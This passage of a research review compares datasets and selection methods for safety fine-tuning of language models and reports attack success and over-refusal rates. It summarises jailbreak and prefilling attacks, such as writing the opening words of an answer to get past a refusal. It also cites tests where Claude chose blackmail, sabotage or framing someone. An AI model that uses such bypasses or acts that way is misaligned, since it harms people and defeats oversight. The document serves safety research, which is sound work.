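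Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the original results in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*. They trained 7B, 8B and 14B models on both datasets and graded them with Llama Guard 3. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Test | No safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (direct harmful requests) | 45% | 34% | 1% |
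| Jailbreak-R1 (disguised requests) | 48% | 40% | 10% |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 50% | 44% | 22% |
| Fortress (disguised requests) | 48% | 47% | 29% |
| Trotter (attacks on the reasoning) | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| HCoT (attacks on the reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94% | 99% | 86% |

*All rows except the last give attack success rates, so lower is better.*

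STAR-1 therefore does outperform SafeChain, at least on direct and disguised requests. Its advantage was largest on StrongReject, whose requests are closest to plain harmful questions, and disappeared on attacks that exploit the model's reasoning. On Trotter, SafeChain was slightly better for all three models. STAR-1 also made the models refuse more harmless prompts, while SafeChain made them refuse fewer.

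### Whole pools and random samples

Tomar and colleagues trained models on all 13,604 UnsafeChain examples and on a random 1,000, which tests the effect of size within one pool. On StrongReject, the 7B model's safety rate was 58% with the full set, 26% with the random 1,000 and 30% with the 1,000 hard cases. But most of UnsafeChain's examples come from the same collections as two of the tests, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the results differ when the tests are split by source.

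| Model | StrongReject and WildJailbreak, random 1,000 | Same tests, full set | JailbreakBench and WildChat, random 1,000 | Same tests, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 50.3% | 63.1% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| 7B | 43.8% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| 1.5B | 22.1% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 73.3% |

*Average safety rates. The first two tests share their sources with the training data.*

The full set was better by 13 to 34 points on tests that share a source with the training data, and by less than 4 points on the others. WildChat has little room for improvement, since even the untrained models were safe on about 95% of it. JailbreakBench has plenty of room, and the full set did better there by 8.7 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the 8B model, but slightly worse for the 7B model.

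Even the large gains may come from longer training rather than more examples. Every model went through its training data twice, so the full set produced nearly 14 times as many updates as the random sample. Two passes over 1,000 examples may be too little training. Repeating the small set until the number of updates matched would have tested this.

The cleanest comparison of sizes is in Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They trained models on each of three safety datasets, both in full and on a random sample of 2,400 examples, and kept the other training settings the same. Two of the datasets, TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core, contain only harmful requests with safe answers. The third, WildJailbreak, also contains harmless requests that look harmful. The base models were Qwen3.5 9B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with no safety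 training. The last row of the table for each model is the team's own selected set.

| Base model | Training set | Unsafe answers, random 2,400 | Unsafe answers, full set | Harmless requests refused, random 2,400 | Harmless requests refused, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.3% | 2.0% | 52% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 | TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 3.1% | 2.5% | 48% | 51% |
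| Llama 3.1 | WildJailbreak (262,000) | 17.7% | 10.8% | 37% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 | Less Is Safer (2,400) | – | 4.4% | – | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 | TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 5.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 | TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 4.2% | 3.9% | 35% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 | WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.2% | 10.1% | 33% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 | Less Is Safer (2,400) | – | 9.7% | – | 16% |

*Averages over six sets of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones.*

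Training on the full set led to fewer unsafe answers than training on the small selected set in all six cases, but the difference was less than 2.4 percentage points in five of them. For Qwen3.5, training on 109 times as much WildJailbreak data reduced unsafe answers by 0.1 points. The exception is Llama 3.1 with WildJailbreak, where the full set cut unsafe answers from 17.7% to 10.8%.

The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. Training on 2,400 random examples from either TRIDENT dataset made both models safer than training on all 262,000 from WildJailbreak. STAR-1 is also smaller than SafeChain and comes from a different source, so its better results would be weak evidence for selection without the comparison to medium-scored examples.

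### Less Is Safer

The selected set in that table, which Li, Yu and colleagues call Less Is Safer, has 2,400 examples. For the first half they chose harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B in place of a judge's score. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits that activity into many thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or copyright. Li, Yu and colleagues counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety prompts than on general ones. They then built up the set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

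$$\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety-related features that $x$ activates and no earlier choice did, and $|x|$ is its length in words. Without the division by length, the method favours long jailbreak prompts, and the trained model then handles short, direct requests worse.

The second half consists of borderline prompts. One model rewrites a harmless request to look more dangerous, a safety classifier classifies the new version as safe or unsafe, and a judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, checks that the request is still harmless. An experienced annotator approved 91% of a sample of 200.

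Less Is Safer had the best combined score for safety and usefulness, with 82.3 for Llama 3.1 and 87.1 for Qwen3.5. The next best full dataset, WildJailbreak, scored 79.4 and 79.7. The lead over WildJailbreak came mainly from fewer unsafe answers with Llama 3.1 and from fewer refusals of harmless requests with Qwen3.5. Both TRIDENT datasets led to fewer unsafe answers than Less Is Safer, even when cut to 2,400 random examples. Less Is Safer still scored higher overall because its models refused far fewer harmless requests.

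The borderline half appears to explain the lower refusal rates. Li, Yu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on 2,400 harmful prompts chosen by features and no borderline ones. The model gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time and refused 56% of harmless requests. With a random 2,400 prompts from the same pool, it gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time and refused 52% of harmless requests. At this size, the selection method had almost no effect on safety and slightly increased over-refusal.

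Selection helped more with a smaller set. With 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, choosing by features reduced unsafe answers to 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for random choice. However, 2,400 random examples from the same pool reduced them to 3.1% in the main comparison. If both tests used the same training settings, doubling the number of examples helped more than selecting them. It is also unclear whether covering more features caused the improvement, because a set chosen to cover as few as possible did about as well as a random one (13.2%).

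### Fifteen thousand examples and one thousand

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on STAR-1, on RealSafe (15,000 examples) and on a new set of 1,000 examples. To build the new set, the researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had DeepSeek-R1 answer the resulting 4,000 prompts. They used the ReasoningShield classifier to remove unsafe answers, then drew 1,000 at random from the rest. They also added 100 harmless prompts from XSTest.

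| Training set | Attack success, 7B | Harmless prompts refused, 7B | Attack success, 32B | Harmless prompts refused, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (1,000) | 18.7% | 34.0% | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe (15,000) | 3.3% | 36.0% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| New set (1,000) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 7.3% |

The 7B model trained on RealSafe clearly resisted attacks better than the one trained on STAR-1. Attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time against the RealSafe model and 18.7% against the STAR-1 model. Each rate covers only 150 answers, from 50 questions under three conditions, but the difference is 23 answers. Most of these came from PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewording its request in response to the target's replies. PAIR succeeded 8% of the time against the RealSafe model and 42% against the STAR-1 model. None of the 50 questions succeeded against either model when asked directly.

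Models trained on the new set were about as safe as those trained on RealSafe, with a fifteenth of the examples. The new set was behind by five answers for the 7B model and ahead by three for the 32B model, differences too small to show which set is safer. Its low over-refusal is harder to interpret, because Zhang, Loye and colleagues put 100 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts in their training set and tested refusal on the other 150. STAR-1 and RealSafe did not include XSTest prompts, so part of the gap between 6.7% and 34.0% may come from familiarity with the test.

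These differences can't be attributed to size alone, because the three sets contain different prompts. As a partial check, Zhang, Loye and colleagues also made a 1,000-example set using RealSafe's own instructions to DeepSeek-R1. The 7B model trained on this set had an attack success rate of 14.7%, compared with 3.3% when trained on RealSafe's 15,000 examples. For the 32B model, the rates were 7.3% and 5.3%. More examples may have helped the smaller model, although the prompts still differed.

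The team also varied the size of its own sets from 100 to 2,000 examples. Going from 100 to 1,000 made the 7B model much safer and slightly increased over-refusal, and the team recommends about 1,000. It tested nothing larger than 2,000, so the experiment shows that 100 examples are too few but not at what size more data stops helping.

The instructions for writing the answers had a much larger effect. When DeepSeek-R1 answered the prompts with no special instructions, the average attack success rate across four models was 41%. With instructions to refuse harmful requests at once and not to consider other ways of fulfilling them, the rate was 6%. Both sets had 1,000 harmful prompts from the same source and passed the same safety filter.

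### A filter that made the data worse

Zhang, Loye and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for risky patterns in the reasoning and found out why the first of those sets worked so badly. ReasoningShield had removed most of these patterns, but one rose from 33% of the examples to 66%. In this pattern, which they call weak vacillation, the model firmly decides not to give the harmful information but considers going along with the rest of the request, such as a persona or a fictional setting. A safety filter accepts such an answer because it is harmless, but a model that learns the habit becomes easier to manipulate.

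Zhang, Loye and colleagues then compared three sets of 250 examples that had all passed ReasoningShield. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation did not lower the attack success rate. Removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%. Because the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that a judge's selection can make a model safer when the judge screens for the right fault. The comparison is also an example of an accurate filter making a harmful habit more common in the training set. The stricter selection would have kept 6.6% of the original answers, close to STAR-1's 5.8%, and they chose to change the instructions instead.

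A different way to find useful examples is to look at where the model being trained goes wrong. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse. In many poorly protected reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. For each training prompt they measured the size of this drop,

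$$m = |\,\bar{s}_{\text{plateau}} - s_{\text{final}}\,|$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{plateau}}$ is the average refusal score during the stable part of the reasoning and $s_{\text{final}}$ is the score at the end. They then trained only on the prompts with the largest drops.

Yin and colleagues report that training on a small selected share of the data brought attack success on harmful requests below 5%, an improvement comparable to that from filtering with a language model judge. The selected share is 1.7% according to the abstract and 1.3% according to the introduction. The method favours prompts on which the model's refusal breaks down, whereas SafeChain's rule tends to remove prompts that draw unsafe answers. Comparable results from such a different rule suggest that an effective small set can be found without a judge's quality score.

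### Does selection beat a random draw?

Research on general-purpose training gives a reason to compare selected sets with random ones. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested four selection methods, including AlpaGasus's scoring by GPT-3.5, on four datasets. They compared each method with three random draws, using LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the models' answers. DEITA combines a quality score with a check that each new example differs from those already chosen.

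Rankings also changed with the size of the set and with the test. On one dataset, a method called Cherry was the best of the four at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Random selection came last on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions but was competitive when more tests were included. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one, training on all the data beat every subset. A developer who tries a selection method at one size and on one test can't assume the result will hold at other sizes or on other tests.

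In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on much larger pools, of about 1 million and 440,000 examples. The methods score examples without an outside judge, mostly using the model being trained. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and none was significantly better than five random draws. The statistical test used few scores and could have missed a modest benefit, but most methods' averages fell within or below the range of the random draws.

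In one case in that study, the best and worst random draws differed by 2.4 points on average, so a single random baseline can make a selection method look good or bad by luck. Training on the whole pool beat the average random draw in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. The random draws held only 1% to 2% of the data, so most of the benefit came from a small part of it, as in Li, Yu and colleagues' safety tests.

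The 2026 results described earlier are mixed. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, selection by a judge often beat a random baseline, but in Pandia and colleagues' experiment, selection by difficulty usually did not.

The table sets out the main comparisons. Where a study trained several models, it gives the range of their results.

| Training set or study | Size | Selector | Writer of the answers | Random baseline from the same pool | Grader | Result |
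|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | None | Llama Guard | 90–93% safe; medium-scored examples 76–84% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | Llama Guard | Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 1,000 | Llama Guard | 71% safe; baseline 66–67% |
| UnsafeChain | 13,604 | Llama Guard | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | Llama Guard 3 | 65–71% safe; baseline 46–63% |
| RealSafe | 15,000 | Filter for explicit refusals | DeepSeek-R1 | None | Llama Guard 3 | 3–5% of attacks succeed |
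| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | 1,000 | ReasoningShield, then a random draw | DeepSeek-R1 | None from the unfiltered pool | Llama Guard 3 | 3–7% of attacks succeed |
| Less Is Safer | 2,400 | Internal features, with Gemini 3.0 Flash checking borderline prompts | TRIDENT's existing answers and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 2,400 | Llama Guard 4 and the tests' own classifiers | 4–10% unsafe; baseline 2–5% |
| Diddee and Ippolito | 1,000 to 10,000 | GPT-3.5 and three other methods | People and models | Three draws | GPT-4 Turbo and standard tests | One method consistently better on AlpacaEval |
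| Xia and colleagues | 10,000 | Six methods without an outside judge | People and models | Five draws | Standard tests | None significantly better |

The two sets with the strongest safety results for their size, STAR-1 and the one by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, are among those without a random baseline from the unfiltered pool. A developer could fill this gap for STAR-1 by training on several random draws of 1,000 examples from the pool of 40,961, and on the whole pool, with the same number of updates each time. The answers already exist, so the main work left would be the training, which took under an hour per run for the 8B model.

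### After reinforcement learning

All of these comparisons stop after fine-tuning, but many developers follow it with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues added that step to their models, rewarding safe answers to harmful prompts and safe, helpful answers to harmless ones. The prompts included those in STAR-1. The attack success rates on WildJailbreak below are averaged over the three models.

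| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 50% | 8% |
| SafeChain | 44% | 9% |
| STAR-1 | 22% | 4% |

After reinforcement learning, the gap between STAR-1 and SafeChain fell from 22 points to 5, and for the 14B model it disappeared. Reinforcement learning without safety fine-tuning also left models far less vulnerable than STAR-1 alone did. STAR-1 was still the better starting point for the two smaller models. But for a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning, these results suggest that the choice between a small selected set and a large one matters much less than the fine-tuning results alone imply.

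## Why could a thousand examples be enough?

There are four main explanations for why a small safety set can work. Fine-tuning may mostly bring out behaviour the model already has. Large sets may be redundant. A short training run may do less damage to the model's other abilities. The source and content of the answers may matter more than how many there are. These explanations are compatible, and each fits some of the results on set size. The evidence is strongest for the last one, though it suggests that what the answers contain matters more than who wrote them.

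### Behaviour the model already has

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough to teach refusal, because pretraining has already taught the model what is dangerous and what a refusal looks like.

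LIMA provides little evidence about safety. Its 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the answer fully or partly refused a toxic or malicious request. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou, Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed.

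Critics have objected that training adds more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The model trained on the task examples did much better on that task than the one trained on LIMA's.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied with a more precise version of the hypothesis. For a model with parameters $\theta$, they define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as

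$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P$ is a program that can use the model, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any prompt or training data it contains. The hypothesis then says that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks. A program of 545 bytes raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics from below 30% to 72%. One of about 150 kilobytes reached 78%, and much longer programs did little better.

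Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition suggests that whether a thousand examples are enough depends on the target, though they did not test safety. A model may need very little new information to refuse most plainly harmful requests, but far more to resist nearly all disguised ones. This would fit STAR-1's results, which were best on direct requests and no better than SafeChain's on attacks that exploit the model's reasoning.

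*ThinkSafe* has more direct evidence that some models can already refuse. Before each harmful prompt, it adds an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. Llama Guard then rejected 0.16% of Qwen3 8B's answers and 12.9% of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. But a model that refuses when told to may still fail to identify which requests to refuse. According to the paper, the method may fail on models with no earlier safety training.

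### Does a small set teach a shallow habit?

If a model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, training may only need to change how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this on 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

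They then compared each model with its safety-trained version at every position $t$ in a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum covers every possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero when both models give the next token the same probabilities. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed the opening words. An attacker who can write the opening words for the model can get past the refusal. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer's opening, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

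Qi and colleagues found this habit in Meta's and Google's own chat models, which didn't come from a thousand selected examples, and their explanation doesn't depend on the size of the training set. People rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, so fine-tuning can't teach that recovery, and more of the usual examples wouldn't help. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models' tendency to continue a text consistently with how it began.

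The form of the examples and the training method affect how far into an answer the effects of safety training reach. Qi and colleagues extended these effects by training on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and made unsafe text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times as large as with standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The change in the model's probabilities spread across the whole assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

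STAR-1's examples also include reasoning before the answer, which may make their effect less shallow, and they worked less well without it. Kim and Kim's models learned to refuse even from answers with no stock refusal, so a small set can teach more than an opening phrase. Nobody appears to have run the direct test, which would be to calculate $D_t$ for models trained on 1,000 and on 40,000 examples from the same pool.

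Shallow refusals don't prove the superficial alignment hypothesis. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but doesn't establish that later training affects only style. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity can signal harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. This suggests that the model has the relevant knowledge but that its training hasn't fully connected that knowledge to stopping.

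### Redundant examples

A large set may also contain many examples of the same few cases. Suppose that every request belongs to a case $k$, such as a fake email from a bank, and that this case makes up a share $p_k$ of the pool. The chance that a new request from the pool belongs to a case already present in a random sample of $n$ examples is

$$\text{coverage}(n) = \sum_k p_k\,\big[1 - (1-p_k)^n\big]$$

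The table applies this to a hypothetical pool with 100 common cases (0.8% of the pool each), 300 uncommon ones (0.05% each) and 1,000 rare ones (0.005% each).

| Examples | Common cases included | Uncommon cases included | Rare cases included | New requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 5% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39% | 5% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 97% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 99% |

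Going from 1,000 examples to 40,000 adds only 13 percentage points of coverage, so a test with the same mix of requests as the pool might show little improvement. But the share of rare cases included rises from 5% to 86%, and an attacker can choose rare cases. To have a 95% chance of including a particular case, a developer needs about $3/p_k$ random examples, which is 6,000 for an uncommon case here and 60,000 for a rare one. These figures are too pessimistic if training on one case also helps with others, as it often does.

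Redundancy would explain why Li, Yu and colleagues' random samples of 2,400 examples usually worked almost as well as the full sets. LIMA's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model are also consistent with this explanation. Training on 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange led to more helpful answers than training on 2,000 similar "how to" prompts from wikiHow, and adding examples without adding variety brought little benefit. However, the two websites differ in other ways, and the experiments didn't measure safety.

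Redundancy can't explain why STAR-1 beat the much larger SafeChain, because removing redundant examples should only let a small set nearly match a large one from the same source.

### Staying close to the starting model

Fine-tuning on fewer examples usually means fewer updates, which may leave the model closer to its starting point and so protect its other abilities. Staying close to that point can't explain an improvement in safety, because a model with no safety training hasn't moved at all.

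There is only modest evidence that small sets protect reasoning. *ThinkSafe* compared STAR-1 and SafeChain on seven reasoning models. At the paper's batch size of eight, training takes about 625 updates on STAR-1 and about 15,000 on SafeChain. Scores on four reasoning tests fell by an average of 0.9 points across the models with STAR-1 and 1.5 points with SafeChain. Training for 24 times as many updates therefore made little difference overall, although the smallest models lost more with SafeChain.

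When the same models trained for nearly as many updates on their own answers to SafeChain's prompts, their reasoning scores rose by an average of 1.1 points. The source of the answers therefore seems to affect reasoning more than the length of training does.

*ThinkSafe* also explains this mathematically. Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution of answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those answers that a safety filter accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

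$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The first term is the smallest change that makes every answer acceptable. It is 0.7 if the filter accepts half of the model's answers and 4.6 if it accepts one in a hundred. The second term is zero only if the training answers have the same distribution as the model's own accepted answers. Using another model's answers normally makes the second term larger, and that part of the change isn't needed to satisfy the filter.

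Another result from the paper shows that closeness alone achieves little. The researchers had Qwen3 8B answer the prompts without the instruction to refuse, applied SafeChain's five-answer rule, and trained the model on the answers that passed. The average of its harmful-answer rates on three tests and its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. The rule had mostly kept prompts that the model already handled safely.

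The number of updates is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 87.9% with six updates on 100 harmful examples.

### Who wrote the answers?

The main evidence that the source of the answers affects safety comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues' *More is Less* (2025). They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same initial fine-tuning. They then built preference pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, and trained each model on each version with DPO.

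In three versions, the rejected answer came from the model being trained, and the preferred answer was either the one a person chose in the original dataset, one from GPT-4o or one from a larger open model. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a group written by six small models, by all 11 models in the study, or only by the model being trained. The last version used the dataset's original human-labelled pairs. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

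| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's answer over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model's answer over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
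| Best and worst from all 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Best and worst of own answers | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |

*Attack success rates, so lower is better.*

Every model was safest when it had written both answers in each pair. In a separate experiment with general prompts, the source of the answers made almost no difference to scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

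Wang, Chen and colleagues think answers from different models are too easy to tell apart by style. A simple linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the trained model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the best and worst of a model's own answers overlapped. With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss also dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. The DPO formula shows why this could be harmful. A pair's influence on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)])$, which is 0.5 at the start of training. If the model learns to favour GPT-4o's style until the scaled gap, $\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]$, reaches 5, that influence falls to 0.007, and the model learns almost nothing more about safety from the pair.

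This account is plausible, but the experiments don't confirm it. Attack success was lowest when the answers were moderately easy to separate, not when they were hardest. The researchers also matched the pairs in turn for length, formatting and relevance to the prompt. Attack success was 51% before matching and 49%, 60% and 53% after each respective match, so none of these features explains the problem.

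Part of the difference may come from how the pairs were labelled. In the GPT-4o version, the model's own answer is always the rejected one, even when it is safe. When a reward model picked both answers in each pair from all 11 models, the average attack success rate was 22%, much closer to the 14% for a model's own answers.

The result also depends on the measure. The paper's second measure searches answers for stock refusal phrases, and on it the pairs from all 11 models gave the safest results for five of the six models and tied for the sixth. GPT-4o's grades are probably more accurate, since a model can apologise and then comply. Every version used 10,000 prompts, so the study doesn't show whether the source of the pairs matters more than the number of examples.

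The models in *ThinkSafe* also train on their own answers. On Qwen3 8B, its average of harm and over-refusal was 4.50%, against 11.50% for a control trained on the same prompts. On the three harm tests alone, the averages were 5.6% and 14.7%. But the control learned only a fixed opening phrase about thinking of safety first, so this comparison tests whether a full answer teaches more than an opening and doesn't show who should write the answer.

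A closer comparison is SafeChain, which has the same prompts but another model's answers, and scored 29.44%. The two answering models also had different instructions, as only Qwen3 8B was told to refuse the harmful prompts.

Training on another model's answers can improve safety more than training on a model's own. *ThinkSafe* exchanged data between models, with the same instructions to refuse, and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's safety improved by 14.3 points with answers from Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 8.0 points with its own. STAR-1's 1,000 examples, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, also beat self-written answers on one of the seven main models (13.6% against 19.1%). But exchanging data consistently harmed reasoning, and Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points on the reasoning tests after training on the DeepSeek model's answers. A model's own answers therefore seem to protect its reasoning more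 reliably than they improve its safety.

### What the answers teach

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training sets in which Claude wrote all the answers, so authorship can't explain the differences in their results. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

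| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with Claude behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A judge had checked the roughly 10,000 conversations in the first training set to confirm that Claude never took the harmful action, yet training on them had only a small effect. For the next set, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions that encouraged it to reason about its values, then removed those instructions before training. Claude behaved correctly in both sets, so a judge that looked only at its actions could not have distinguished them. The results were similar when the sets had 8,000 conversations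 each.

Training on the advice carried over best to new situations. In these examples a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, so they differed most from the test, but they matched the effect of 28 times as much test-like data. They also led to the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like situations had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. The quality of the answers was essential. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), the misalignment rate was 19%.

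A small set of good answers can be very efficient, but a larger set of equally good answers may still help. Increasing test-like data with ethical reasoning from 29 million to 85 million tokens cut misbehaviour from about 3% to 1%. In another experiment, which trained models on documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

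A developer could separate the explanations by extending the comparison proposed earlier for STAR-1, between random draws and the whole pool. The experiment would use one model and independently vary the number of examples (a random 1,000 or the whole pool), the number of updates (40 or 1,600), and the source of the answers (the model itself with the safety policy, DeepSeek-R1 with the policy, or DeepSeek-R1 without it). Comparing the three sources would separate the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of the policy.

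| Explanation | Comparison | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing behaviour | Categories of harm in the training set and categories left out | 1,000 examples improve safety about equally in both |
| Redundancy | 1,000 examples and the whole pool, with equal updates | Similar safety on common requests, but the whole pool is better on rare ones |
| Closeness to the starting model | 40 updates and 1,600, with the same examples | The longer run harms reasoning, whatever the size of the set |
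| Source and content of the answers | The three kinds of answer, with equal examples and updates | Changing the answers affects safety more than changing their number |

The tests should include attacks that supply the opening words of an answer, to show whether training on the small sets produces shallower refusals. The developer should use only prompts for which all three kinds of answer pass the same filter, because otherwise hard prompts would drop out of some sets more often than others. With three repeats, the design needs 36 training runs. At the speed Wang and colleagues reported for STAR-1's 8-billion-parameter model, these would take about 23 days on eight graphics cards, with the longer runs taking up nearly all of that time.

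## Which corrections reduce these biases?

The distortions have different causes, so no single correction removes them all. Finer scoring scales break ties, scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces halo effects, and generating new answers to failed prompts keeps hard prompts in the set. None of these changes removes the judge's own bias. To find errors in the judge's scores, a developer has to compare them with something else, such as its scores for similar examples, other judges' verdicts or people's labels. The comparison can't reveal errors that both sources share.

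### Correcting scores from similar examples

*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* describes DS2, a method that corrects a judge's scores without human labels. The judge rates each example from 1 to 10, and DS2 compresses the ratings to a 0 to 5 scale. It then uses embeddings to find each example's two nearest neighbours and counts how often the three scores agree. From these counts it estimates a transition matrix, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge gives a score of $j$ to an example that deserves $i$.

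The matrix shows roughly how many examples at each score are scored wrongly. DS2 corrects about that many, starting with those whose scores differ most from their neighbours' scores. It limits the changes so that it doesn't pull too many high scores down to the most common one. It then selects examples in order of corrected score. Among examples with the same score, it takes those furthest from their neighbours first, which adds variety.

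A judge that only passes or fails examples makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Suppose it passes 54% of the pool, passes both an example and its nearest neighbour in 37.8% of cases, and passes an example and both neighbours in 30.78%. Let $q$ be the share of good examples, $a$ the chance that the judge passes a bad one, and $b$ the chance that it passes a good one. If neighbours deserve the same verdict and the judge's errors on them are independent, then

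$$(1-q)a + qb = 0.54, \qquad (1-q)a^2 + qb^2 = 0.378, \qquad (1-q)a^3 + qb^3 = 0.3078$$

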